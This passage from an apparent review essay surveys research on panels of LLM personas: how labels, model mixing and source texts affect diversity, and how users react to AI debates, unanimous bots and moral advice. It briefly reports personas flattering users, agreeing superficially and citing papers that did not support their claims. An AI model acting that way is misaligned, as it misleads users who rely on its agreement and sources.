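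More varied opinions don't necessarily make a panel more accurate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave 23 small models questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Three copies of a model debated each question, either without personas or as characters such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Average accuracy was 84.4 per cent without personas and 81.9 per cent with the most distinct trio of personas the researchers could find. Trios of nearly identical personas generally did even worse. Making the personas more distinct didn't make their first answers disagree more often, perhaps because a Zen master and an accountant have no reason to disagree about school arithmetic. Personas might matter more on a contested question such as capital punishment.

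*OMIT the Action* (2026) uses philosophical personas only to identify disputed moral scenarios, and leaves the right answer open. Five personas, based on the ethics of Bentham, Kant, Aristotle, Nel Noddings and T. M. Scanlon, respond to each scenario, and the researchers keep those on which at least two personas conflict. The personas don't have to represent the philosophers very faithfully for this to work, but the researchers will miss a dispute if the shared model leads all five to the same answer.

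### The same cast on six models

The same persona label may also produce a different character on a different model. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had a cast of personas draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, a digital-rights expert and a neutral secretary. Half of the sessions added an authoritarian adversary called the Hegemon. One model played every persona in a session. The 40 sessions covered six model families and produced 627 clauses.

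The choice of model had a large effect on the constitutions. Half of the clauses produced with the Chinese company Z-AI's model covered freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The choice of model also changed how the characters behaved. The libertarian voted against 37.2 per cent of provisions on Google's Gemini but none on Elephant Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer. The Hegemon opposed 94 per cent of provisions on Z-AI's model and none on Mistral's or Elephant. Its opening proposals on those two were already cooperative, so the other members hadn't persuaded it to change. A builder who has tested a combative Nietzsche on one model would need to retest it after switching to another.

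Adding the Hegemon made no detectable difference to the themes of the constitutions, even with models where the Hegemon opposed the others. Under majority rule, one dissenter among six voters couldn't block anything. Ricaud and Galushko ran each combination of model and conditions only once or twice, so they could have missed a small effect, or one that appears with only one model.

Debate didn't make the clauses more original either. The researchers measured how much each clause differed in wording and meaning from national constitutions and digital-rights law, and found no significant difference between the proposals before and after the debate. The debate did shift the emphasis somewhat. When separate models drafted constitutions from the opening proposals and again from the debate, the share of clauses on non-discrimination rose from 4.2 to 6.9 per cent and the share on transparency fell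 from 14.3 to 11.5 per cent.

### Mixing models in one panel

Ricaud and Galushko never combined model families in one session. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested both single-model and mixed groups of three, which wrote research proposals. DeepSeek-V3 played every member of the single-model groups, while DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each played one member of the mixed groups. The scores below estimate the number of distinct ideas among the proposals on a topic.

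| Group | One model | Three models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 | +34% |
| A leader and two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 | +15% |
| First-year doctoral students, as equals | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

Only the 34 per cent gain was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues argue that members of a hierarchy defer to authority and that mixing models disrupts this, while a group of equals has little deference to disrupt. Transcripts from the single-model groups support the claim about deference. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61 per cent of leader-led sessions and opened by pushing back in fewer than 1 per cent.

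The claim that mixing doesn't help groups of equals is doubtful, though. The mixed groups in the table held 25 sessions on each of five topics, while the single-model groups held 50 sessions on each of 20 topics. This kind of score tends to rise with the number of proposals, which puts the mixed groups at a disadvantage. In a larger test, where both kinds of group had the same number of topics and sessions, mixing raised the score for groups of equals from 2.75 to 3.40, with gains on 19 of the 20 topics.

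Some of this gain may not come from mixing. The comparison has no groups made up entirely of GPT-4o or entirely of Claude, and one of those models might produce more varied ideas than DeepSeek on its own. The scores also compare final proposals from separate sessions, so they show that a mixed group is less likely to produce the same proposal every time. That helps a user who runs a panel repeatedly, but it is weak evidence of how many ideas appear in a single run.

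On questions with known answers, panels that mix different models are better at correcting mistakes than panels of one model, but debate may not be necessary. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for single-model teams. Yet a simple vote among nine separate answers from the same mix of models was about one percentage point more accurate than the mixed teams' debates. Accuracy depended mainly on how good the individual models were.

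How much independence a new model adds depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini on four tasks. The scores showed little or no positive correlation on three tasks and moderate correlations, from 0.38 to 0.50, on the fourth. With the error correlations from the product-label project described earlier, six members from one model family would count as about 1.6 independent voices, and six from different families as about 2.2. Mixing models may also make members harder to sway, as it did in Qian's committees, but that helps only if they are right to resist.

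### When everyone reads the same text

Several members may give a text a closer reading than one would, but they can't add information that the text lacks. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a passage supported a claim. A sceptic looked for gaps and contradictions, an advocate looked for support, and a subject expert checked details such as names and quantities. All three read the same passage, answered separately, then read one another's arguments and answered again.

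The second round added little, because a typical argument in it was very close in meaning to something a member had already said. The advocate and the expert also made largely the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.86 between their errors. The sceptic was more independent, especially on the harder passages. The average correlation across all three pairs was 0.67, which makes the panel equivalent to about 1.3 independent members.

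Ji also tried seven ways of rewriting the members' instructions. The panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under the original instructions and every rewrite. The best rewrite fixed seven items, all ones on which the panel had previously declined to decide. The new instructions made the panel more likely to decide but gave it no new information. The study can't show whether the panel beats a single judge, because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. The panel's advantage ranged from 8.5 points on one dataset to −4.4 on another, and the 8.5-point advantage became a small loss when Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead.

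Everything the members of such a panel say comes from the model's training, its prompt and some randomness. Discussion can still help, because one member may notice a sentence that another overlooked or work out a consequence that nobody had considered. But on Zohny's first panel, the disability-rights advocate claimed that researchers had validated the prognosis scores only on non-disabled patients. The other members could agree or object, but they couldn't look up the validation studies. The care ethicist cited two papers that, as Zohny later found, didn't support the claims attached to them. Another ten rounds could have made the panel more or less confident in those citations, but the members still couldn't have checked them against the papers.

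A model from another family has different training, so in principle it can provide information the others lack. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found little benefit from using one when the answer depended on a supplied set of passages. In their system, one role argued for or against a claim with quotations from the passages, another looked for counter-evidence, and an auditor judged what each quotation established. Using an auditor from a different family didn't make the verdicts more accurate, or more independent of those a single judge gave.

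Asking one small model repeatedly worked about as well as using the system of roles. The model alone judged 186 of 300 claims correctly. Taking its majority answer over five runs, with the passages in different orders, raised this to 196. Replacing the model's answer with the role system's verdict, whenever that system reached one, gave 195.

### Giving each member something different to read

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used a task called a hidden profile to study groups whose members know different things. Suppose three people must choose between protocols A and B. All of them know the same two points in favour of B, and each also knows one point in favour of A that the others don't. Alone, each person knows two points for B and one for A, and so chooses B. Together they know three points for A and two for B, so A is the better choice if the points matter equally.

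Discussion has a clear purpose in tasks where members hold different clues because, as *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out, nobody can assemble those clues by questioning one member repeatedly. But members still have to share them. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models, and argues that a group must find and use the right evidence before it settles on an answer. Wan and colleagues' groups also began with different facts, but lost many of them while reaching agreement.

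Giving a member its own documents doesn't necessarily give it more influence. In the law-drafting study, the digital-rights expert could search four documents on digital rights, and it supplied 36 per cent of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace, compared with about 15 per cent for each of the other regular debaters. But it also went first in every session, because the program loaded the personas in alphabetical order of their file names, and Ricaud and Galushko attribute its influence to going first. The Hegemon also had its own documents but didn't go first, and it supplied about as much as an ordinary member in the sessions it attended, which supports their explanation.

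A user could also give every document to one model instead of using a panel. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses this setup as its baseline, on tasks that a single model can solve when it has all the facts. A panel with divided sources can at best match the single model on such tasks. Dividing the sources makes more sense when they are too long for one model to use well, or when reading only one side would help each member build a stronger case.

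### Which change does most

No experiment here varied labels, models and texts together on a contested question, so any ranking is partly guesswork. Where the question depends on facts, new sources probably make the most difference, because only they can supply information that the models lack. Different models come next, since they make somewhat different mistakes and can play the same character very differently. New labels are the easiest change to make, and they may be enough for someone who mainly wants a wider range of considerations. They may also matter more than new sources when people agree on the facts and disagree only about values.

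There is no evidence on this for panels of historical thinkers. *OMIT the Action* comes closest, with a panel of five philosophers, but it used the panel to filter moral scenarios and did not test what makes such a panel work. Nobody seems to have compared a simulated Aristotle, Marx and Mill run on one model with the same three run on separate models, or tested them with and without their own books.

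Results from hidden-profile tasks may not carry over to such a panel. Those tasks give each member some information the others lack, but the model playing Kant was almost certainly trained on *Utilitarianism*. An obscure letter of Mill's would be closer to private information. Neither text contains any facts about ventilators, so retrieving each thinker's works would supply premises and arguments, but the panel would still need modern medical sources.

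When a persona is given both Mill's name and Mill's books, it is hard to tell how much each affects its arguments. Researchers could separate the effects by testing Mill's name without his books, his books without his name, and his name with Kant's books. If the persona with Mill's name and Kant's books still argued like Mill, the name would mostly determine how it argued, and retrieval would mainly add quotations. The researchers would need to repeat each version many times and on several models, and to have specialists judge the arguments without knowing which version produced them.

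## What happens to people who consult a panel

Only trials with real users can show whether panels help people deliberate. No published trial seems to have compared people who consulted simulated historical thinkers about a disputed question with people who did something else. The available evidence is indirect and comes from personas without famous names, chatbots that debate in pairs, and groups of chatbots that all agree.

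*Argumentative Experience* (2024) has the design closest to a trial of a panel. Participants reported their attitudes to eight controversial topics, then used both a search system and a program that staged debates between several personas, on questions such as whether abortion bans should be illegal. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements, logged their actions and interviewed them. The search system is a sensible baseline for testing whether staged debates lead people to read views they would otherwise skip, but the comparison can't show how much the personas contribute, because search results differ from a debate in almost every respect. A single chatbot asked for both sides would be a stronger baseline.

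### Three personas in a student discussion

Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, put personas into group discussions with 45 science and engineering undergraduates. Each group had three students and three personas running on GPT-4o: a social-welfare student who argued from care ethics, a philosophy student who argued from duty, and an engineering student who argued from what was practical. Another program chaired the discussion. Each group played the engineers of a camera-equipped smart lens meant to extend its wearer's memory, and had to work out whom it would affect, what could go wrong and what to do about it.

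Before and after the session, the students rated themselves on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions." Their ratings rose a great deal, by more than one standard deviation. But every student used the personas, so an hour of discussion without AI might have raised the ratings as much. The ratings also measure only what students think they can do, and people who have just spent an hour listing consequences will probably feel able to do so. A better test would be to show the students an unfamiliar product and count the problems they find.

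The students' ratings of one another are more informative, because they compare people and personas in the same discussion. Students rated their human peers above all three personas for contribution, distinct perspectives and influence on their thinking. In interviews, they complained that the personas accepted nearly everything they heard and gave opinions without explaining their reasoning. Yet the students put 59 of their 74 questions (80 per cent) to the personas, when an even spread would have been 60 per cent. They found it easier to question a program than a classmate who might take offence, although one said they got only about 80 per cent of the answer they wanted. Adding a panel to a human group may therefore displace conversations between its members, which they value more.

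One student trusted the social-welfare persona less after it suggested putting an LED in a contact lens, which the student thought made no sense. The same student said they would have excused a human social-welfare student for not knowing engineering. Historical personas could lose users' trust in the same way. A faithful simulation of Aristotle would be wrong about many things, and users may blame his errors on bad software.

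### Judging a claim after two chatbots have argued

The clearest evidence that opposing voices help comes from a study of factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged a claim true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, and then questioned AI advisers over three rounds. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448, for comparison, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

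The last two rows of the table pool the study's figures for advisers that agreed with the person's first answer and advisers that disagreed.

| Who argued | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two chatbots on opposite sides | 63% | 70% |
| One chatbot, for the correct answer | 62% | 84% |
| One chatbot, for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat the single adviser by ten percentage points, 70 against 60. But the 60 is an average: people who heard only the case for the truth did much better than those who heard a debate, and people who heard only the case for a falsehood did much worse. On these figures, a lone adviser that argued for the truth about 70 per cent of the time would have matched the debate. Debate helped mainly by protecting people from a misleading adviser. This protection matters more on a contested question, because the user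 cannot know whether a lone adviser has picked the better side.

Debates protected people with mainstream views the most. A single adviser turned their correct answer into a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions, while a debate did so in 8.6 per cent. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. Because the sessions came from only 68 people, all the differences are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

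Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though it was still poor. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consulting a single adviser. Someone who knew nothing and always answered "50 per cent sure" would score 0.25, which is better than people did with a single adviser.

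### When all the members agree

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one chatbot or with three or five that agreed with one another. All three conditions used the same arguments, divided among however many chatbots there were, so a larger group gave participants no extra information.

When the chatbots opposed the participant, opinions on a six-point scale moved 0.51 points towards the view of a group of three, and 0.16 points away from that of a single chatbot. Five chatbots did not shift opinions significantly more than one did, but they made people feel more pressure to agree. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because unanimous opposition from five was too heavy-handed. This may be right, but each condition had only about 30 people, and the pattern could easily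 change in a larger study. The participants who faced five chatbots were also about seven years younger on average than the others. Among them, younger people reported more pressure than older ones, so age may explain part of the difference.

Participants rated the chatbots' influence as a source of information about equally in all conditions, so they didn't treat the chatbots' agreement as evidence. This was reasonable, since the extra chatbots added no new information. But some participants disliked being left out. One compared the five chatbots to a high-school clique, and another briefly felt like an outsider when the host named the chatbots that agreed with one another. Many panels end with a summary that also names the speakers who agree.

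On factual questions, people seem to treat agreement as evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in an online experiment to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Each model was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants' final answers were more accurate with three models than with one on income (73.7 against 70.6 per cent) and dating (68 against 64), but not on reoffending. Five models were no better than three.

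For cases where people's first answer differed from the panel majority's, the next table shows how often those with three advisers accepted a correction and how often they resisted an error.

| Task | Accepted a correction from a unanimous panel | Accepted one from a 2–1 panel | Resisted an error by a unanimous panel | Resisted one by a 2–1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
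| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a correct answer that the majority opposed, but also more likely to keep a wrong one. Dissent weakened the majority's influence without helping people recognize when the majority was right. Overall, people did slightly better in these cases when the panel was unanimous. On a contested question, nobody can tell whether dissent led a user to keep a correct answer or a wrong one.

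Tsuchiya and Baba also found that people with five advisers gained nothing from the advice when the advisers split three to two. Such splits will be common on a panel of thinkers, since designers choose the thinkers for their disagreements. Any benefit to users would then have to come from the thinkers' reasons rather than from how many thinkers take each side. In a separate comparison, a more human-like presentation made the advisers seem more useful on some tasks but did not increase the pressure to conform on average. None of the advisers had a famous name, and a famous name might affect people differently.

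Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, compared factual questions with questions of value directly. Each of their 127 participants discussed one of each kind with three chatbots over four rounds, reporting their opinion and confidence as they went. The chatbots followed one of three plans:

- all three opposed the participant throughout;
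- one opposed the participant and two gave support;
- one opposed the participant at first, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest, and a lone dissenter changed them least. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This fits the finding that Song's participants felt pressure from a group without taking its agreement as proof. A panel's vote may therefore sway users less on moral questions than the results on factual questions suggest.

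Lee and Lee interpret the slower change with a lone dissenter as a sign of more careful deliberation. A simpler explanation is that two of the three chatbots in that condition told participants they were right. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a measure of the reasons people gave, since a person can keep an opinion through either careful thought or complacency.

The condition in which chatbots changed sides is especially relevant to panels whose members reply to one another. It raised participants' confidence later than unanimous opposition did, but by the end their confidence on factual questions had grown more than that of people who faced a lone dissenter. The chatbots changed sides only because the experimenters had instructed them to. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who watched a robot persuade another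 agent changed their liking for a topic more than people whom the robot addressed directly. If watching a conversion is persuasive, a simulated Kant who gives way to "many experts disagree" could sway a user who would have ignored that remark if it had been made to them directly. Some of Lee and Lee's participants became suspicious when a chatbot switched sides without explaining why, so a short, truthful explanation might help users tell a real concession from an empty one.

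These experiments mostly compare larger groups of machines with smaller ones, so they offer little evidence about how a panel compares with a group of people. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes a human majority in its study of moral judgement. Six actors on a video call all gave the same scripted answers, and the one real participant always spoke third from last. Researchers need a human comparison like this to judge whether the pressure from a panel is weak or strong.

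### Opponents who don't mean it

In Nemeth's experiments, sincere dissenters helped groups more than devil's advocates did. A persona can at best play devil's advocate, and it often fails to do so. Seo and colleagues' personas objected only when a student said something extreme, such as that engineers need not care about ethics. The students had expected more opposition, and thought they would have taken it better from a program than from a classmate.

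A chatbot that argues with people can change their attitudes, even when it has been assigned that role. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 people in total, in which chatbots argued against each participant's most polarised political views, and those views became less extreme. When the chatbot also used active listening and seemed receptive, participants felt warmer towards people on the other side, showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk to opponents again, whether human or AI.

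This doesn't contradict Nemeth, who measured the number and quality of groups' solutions rather than how extreme their opinions were. A less extreme opinion isn't always an improvement, because some extreme opinions are right. The humility and the willingness to keep talking are better signs of deliberation. They also came from the chatbot's manner, which designers can give to a persona whether or not it believes anything.

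*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) suggests that the persona should argue against the user's view rather than ask the user to do so. In its experiment, people argued with a chatbot either for their own view or against it. Those who defended their own view, and so had to deal with the chatbot's objections, softened their position and came to see their opponents more favourably. The researchers expected arguing against one's own view to make people more open-minded, but participants who did this reported weaker cognitive empathy than those who did a comparison task without AI. Comparisons between the AI and non-AI tasks are less reliable than the study's other results, because the tasks differed in design and the groups were too small to detect modest effects.

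Researchers have also put an assigned dissenter into human groups. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) placed 217 students in 93 three-member groups. Some groups were all human, and the others had two humans and an AI teammate that was either warm and keen on consensus or analytical and sceptical. The students got a full explanation of the AI's role only afterwards. Comparing the two kinds of AI teammate can separate the effect of scepticism from the effect of having an AI in the group, but it can't show whether the sceptical AI did as well as a sincere human sceptic, because no condition guaranteed that a group would include one.

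Researchers could test whether a dissenter's sincerity matters by giving all participants the same written objections and varying only whether the author is described as a person who holds the view, a person assigned to defend it, or a program playing Mill. If participants gave better reasons in response to objections attributed to the believer, perceived sincerity would matter even when the words are identical. If not, the advantage of real dissenters in Nemeth's groups probably came from how they argued, which a persona could in principle copy.

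A single remark from one of Seo's students hints that a persona can become the sort of opponent Mill wanted people to imagine. The student said that the care-ethics persona had raised the interests of marginalised people so consistently that the student began to look for solutions while wondering whether the persona would be satisfied. By this account, the student was testing ideas against an objection before anyone had made it.

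### What one chatbot can already do

Several of these effects can occur with only one chatbot, and Hruschka and Appel's participants had no panel. In a randomised experiment with 400 people, reported in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) used a language model to lead participants through staged Socratic questions about their own thinking. They conclude that such a dialogue can raise people's general readiness to accept that they may be wrong, which psychologists usually regard as a stable trait. Their method is close to the single questioner that Lara proposed. A panel would have to do better than this to justify its extra text, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

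*DeliberationBench* (2026) assesses whether a chatbot's influence is healthy by comparing it with that of a deliberative poll, in which a group of citizens read balanced briefings, discuss an issue and give their opinions before and after. The experimenters had people send a chatbot between two and ten messages about proposals on one of twelve policy topics, while a quarter of the participants talked to it about travel instead. They then compared the changes of opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls on the same topics. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, which summarizes the results, reports that opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls.

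This is mildly reassuring, since it would be worrying if chatbots pushed people away from the conclusions they reach in careful discussion with fellow citizens. But the direction of a shift doesn't show whether people weighed reasons or deferred to a fluent program. The standard would be harder to apply to a panel of thinkers, since Marx and Mill should pull a user in different directions.

### AI in the chair

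AI can also help people deliberate by managing their discussion instead of joining it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in Britain in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The program drafted statements that the whole group might support, the members criticised the leading draft, and the program revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Because every opinion came from a person who held it, the Habermas Machine avoided the problem of insincere dissent, but it also could not supply a view that nobody in the group held.

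Later designs combine the two roles. In Seo and colleagues' discussions, a chairing program assigned turns, kept time and posted summaries. Students liked the summaries, partly because the personas wrote faster than the students could read. Some disliked the strict turns, which produced many ideas but made it hard to pursue any of them in depth. A chair that enforces strict turns may therefore hinder the close examination of one argument that Mill had in mind.

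*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a version for one person. The user proposes a topic and discusses it with two models, Command R and Llama 3.3, while a third chairs the discussion and makes sure the user speaks at least once every three turns. A fourth model stays out of the conversation and fills a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions, and a map of claims and their premises. The list of open questions is perhaps the most useful of these for deliberation, because it gives the user something to work on after the discussion ends.

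Twelve people tried ArgsBase and filled in a questionnaire. All agreed that it helped them consider multiple perspectives, and all but one wanted to use such a system again. The study measured users' opinions of the tool, and Turkstra and colleagues call for a direct comparison with single-chatbot tools. One item asked users to name the "major advantage of ArgsBase vs. single LLM tools", which presupposes that it has one. The complaints are more informative because users were less prompted to make them. Users said that the models sometimes tried to please them or disagreed only superficially. This may be partly because Llama's instructions include aiming for an "enjoyable" conversation and working towards "aligning priorities".

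### Enjoyment and learning

People are most likely to meet a simulated historical figure in a school or museum, where it is much easier to observe that they enjoy the conversation than that they learn from it. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* describes HistoryLens, a tool for role-play dialogues with historical figures, and credits it with deepening students' understanding of context and their historical empathy. These benefits are plausible, but to confirm them a teacher would have to compare the students with others who spent the same time on letters and speeches, and test both groups some weeks later. The test would also have to check whether students could tell what the figure really said from what the program made up, because a vivid conversation might fix an invention in memory as firmly as a fact.

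An exhibition in Gothenburg came closer than any of these to a panel of historical thinkers with an audience. For their master's thesis, *Investigating AI-Ethics through Necromancy*, Hagman and Kalm (2026) helped create *Mind Circuits*, a show in a dome theatre in which language models played four dead philosophers of media, including Vilém Flusser, Paul Virilio and Peter Weibel. The show was based on *Home of the Brain*, a virtual-reality artwork from the early 1990s by Monika Fleischmann and Wolfgang Strauss, in which visitors moved through "houses" that represented four thinkers' attitudes to technology, such as Catastrophe for Virilio and Adventure for Flusser.

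In the new version, the audience put questions to the philosophers and watched them debate. Each philosopher had an animated portrait that moved differently for calm and heated speech, and the designers ran part of the system from hidden controls. The theatrical effects served Hagman and Kalm's aim of getting people to reflect on AI, but they could also make an argument seem stronger than it was. An audience can't easily separate what Virilio's persona argued from the feelings the dome produced.

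Hagman and Kalm tested the show on audiences twice before the final performance and changed it in response. Their final survey covered visitors' general attitude to generative AI, how they experienced the philosophers and the interaction, and whom they held accountable for what the personas said. These questions suit a study of design and ethics, but the answers can't show whether anyone left with a better grasp of Flusser's ideas or a stronger argument about technology.

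The thesis concludes that personified AIs might help people recover lost perspectives on the present but will not necessarily produce new knowledge. It also finds that whoever stages such a debate has considerable power, because choosing which people the models imitate gives those people importance.

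## The risks of treating a panel's verdict as authoritative

A debate that ends in a verdict, as K-Dense's Pantheon does with its closing consensus, gives even more power to whoever stages it. A reader who learns that Aristotle, Marx and Mill agree can make four mistakes: taking each persona's answer for the thinker's own view, treating the agreement as independent confirmation, accepting the vote in place of a reason, or forgetting that someone chose the members. Each mistake can occur without the others, so a panel that prevents one may still lead to the others.

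### A dead man's statement in court

An American court has already overturned a decision that relied on a simulated person's words. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, presented an AI-generated video in which a likeness of her brother addressed the court. The judge imposed ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had asked for. An appeals court overturned the sentence in September 2026 (O’Grady, 2026, *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). It upheld the manslaughter conviction but called allowing the video and relying on it a "fundamental error".

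Wales left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would have said, and she did not have the avatar forgive his killer or ask for a particular sentence. The judge also had Wales's own written statement, statements from ten other relatives and letters from dozens of friends. He probably learned little about Pelkey from the video that he couldn't have learned from these, but the video presented Wales's judgement of what Pelkey would have said as though he were saying it. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist who discussed the case with Wales at Harvard in October, objected that "nobody is ever completely predictable."

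A simulated Mill has weaker backing than that video. Wales knew her brother and chose the wording in advance, whereas nobody approves a language model's sentences before the user reads them. A user can at least ask which passage an answer is based on. If the passage addresses the question, as Mill's 1868 speech addresses hanging, the answer can report his view, but if it only supplies a premise, the answer is an interpretation of Mill.

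### Agreement that comes from the model

Suppose a user asks six personas how best to tackle climate change, and all six name renewable energy. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) gives a reason to discount this agreement. The paper compares open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in smaller models without that training. In terms of probability, if a smaller model mentioned renewable energy in 10 per cent of its answers, a larger one would mention it in about 83 per cent.

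The six personas may therefore agree because their model nearly always gives that answer. The user can check by asking the same model the question without any persona. If the answer is the same, the personas' agreement adds almost nothing. If it is different, the agreement probably comes from the personas' instructions or sources, which makes it more interesting, but it is still not independent confirmation because one model interpreted all six thinkers.

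### A vote on hanging

A panel can mislead even when it reports every member's view accurately. Six famous writers left clear opinions on whether the state may execute murderers, so nobody has to simulate them. The table shows two possible panels of five drawn from these six.

| Writer | Main reason | Panel without Hugo | Panel without Rousseau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Murderers deserve death, whatever good or harm follows | For | For |
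| Mill | For the worst murders, hanging deters and is less cruel than a lifetime of hard labour | For | For |
| Rousseau | A murderer breaks the social contract and becomes the state's enemy | For | – |
| Beccaria | Long imprisonment deters better | Against | Against |
| Bentham, in his later work | Nobody can reverse an execution after a wrongful conviction | Against | Against |
| Hugo | The state has no right to take a life | – | Against |
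| Result | | 3–2 for | 3–2 against |

These six writers are evenly divided, so any five of them will split three to two, and the person who decides whom to leave out also decides the verdict. The majority can reverse without any writer changing an answer. Someone also chose the original six. All of them are European men, and the list omits Dostoevsky, whom a Russian court sentenced to death and the Tsar reprieved at the last minute.

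The majority in favour of execution also share no argument. Kant held that the state must never punish someone merely to benefit others, so he could not accept Mill's case for deterrence. Mill, as a utilitarian, could not accept that a murderer must die even if it does no good. Rousseau based punishment on the murderer's having agreed to it, which neither Kant nor Mill did. If the first panel voted on the three reasons for execution separately, each would probably lose by four to one. Philosophers call a closely related problem the discursive dilemma. A legislator who adopted the verdict could not give a condemned prisoner a reason for it, and would still have to find out whether hanging deters anyone, as Mill's argument assumes.

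People seem to care about an adviser's reasons as well as its recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured and appealed to those values. Another made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite, and people chose it most often, in 40 per cent of cases against about 30 for each of the others. However, the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have chosen the third adviser simply because they agreed with its recommendation. People were also warier of letting the advisers act on their behalf than of consulting them. They rejected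 all three in 38 per cent of choices about who could act for them, against 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult on a new task.

### Authority and inspiration

Landes and colleagues base their argument against moral authorities on the difference between telling and showing. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points to the window, she sees the rain for herself. Similarly, an authority machine tells users what is right and encourages them to comply, while an inspiration machine gives them something to think through. A machine's wording doesn't determine which kind it is. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can be an implicit instruction, while a blunt claim that steak is right because it gives pleasure may lead someone to question whether pleasure is a good enough reason.

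Landes and colleagues give three reasons not to defer on moral matters. People who accept that an act is wrong without understanding why will struggle with the next case. People also owe it to their community to use their own judgement, since otherwise they leave others to notice when an authority is mistaken. And virtue takes practice, which people miss when they defer.

Inspiration, unlike deference, doesn't require a sincere or knowledgeable speaker. In another example, Rahij makes his usual joke that Sonja has messed up her statistics, and she realises that she has. Defenders of panels can use this as a partial reply to Mill's demand for opponents who believe what they say. But in a second version, Sonja laughs off the joke and checks her work only after a colleague trained in statistics raises the same question. An inspiration machine therefore needs enough standing for users to take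 it seriously, but not so much that they defer to it, and Mill's name gets users' attention for much the same reason that it invites deference.

Deferring to a reliable adviser is sometimes right, but nobody can show that a panel is reliable on a contested question. A doctor who has to allocate a ventilator quickly should probably follow the hospital's protocol instead of reasoning from Kant's ethics, and people who know that anger is distorting their judgement may do well to trust a friend's. Landes and colleagues allow that someone who follows an authority machine might do the right thing more often. They don't count this as moral improvement, which for them means acquiring better motives, though a patient may reasonably care more about the doctor's decision than about the motives behind it.

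The emphasis on motives is also a problem for the solution Landes and colleagues prefer, an assistant like Lara's that asks Socratic questions. Questioning may make people better at reasoning without making them more motivated to do what is right. A tired user can also just ask the assistant for its verdict.

### How far people defer to AI advice

Experiments suggest that AI advice can substantially change moral judgements. Several have used a dilemma in which pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The 2023 paper *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reported that ChatGPT's advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five varied with the wording of the question, and that people's judgements followed the advice in both directions. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025)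 reported that 70 per cent of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT argued for it, and 27 per cent when it argued against. When ChatGPT recommended pushing without giving an argument, 77 per cent agreed. Attributing the advice to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT made no detectable difference.

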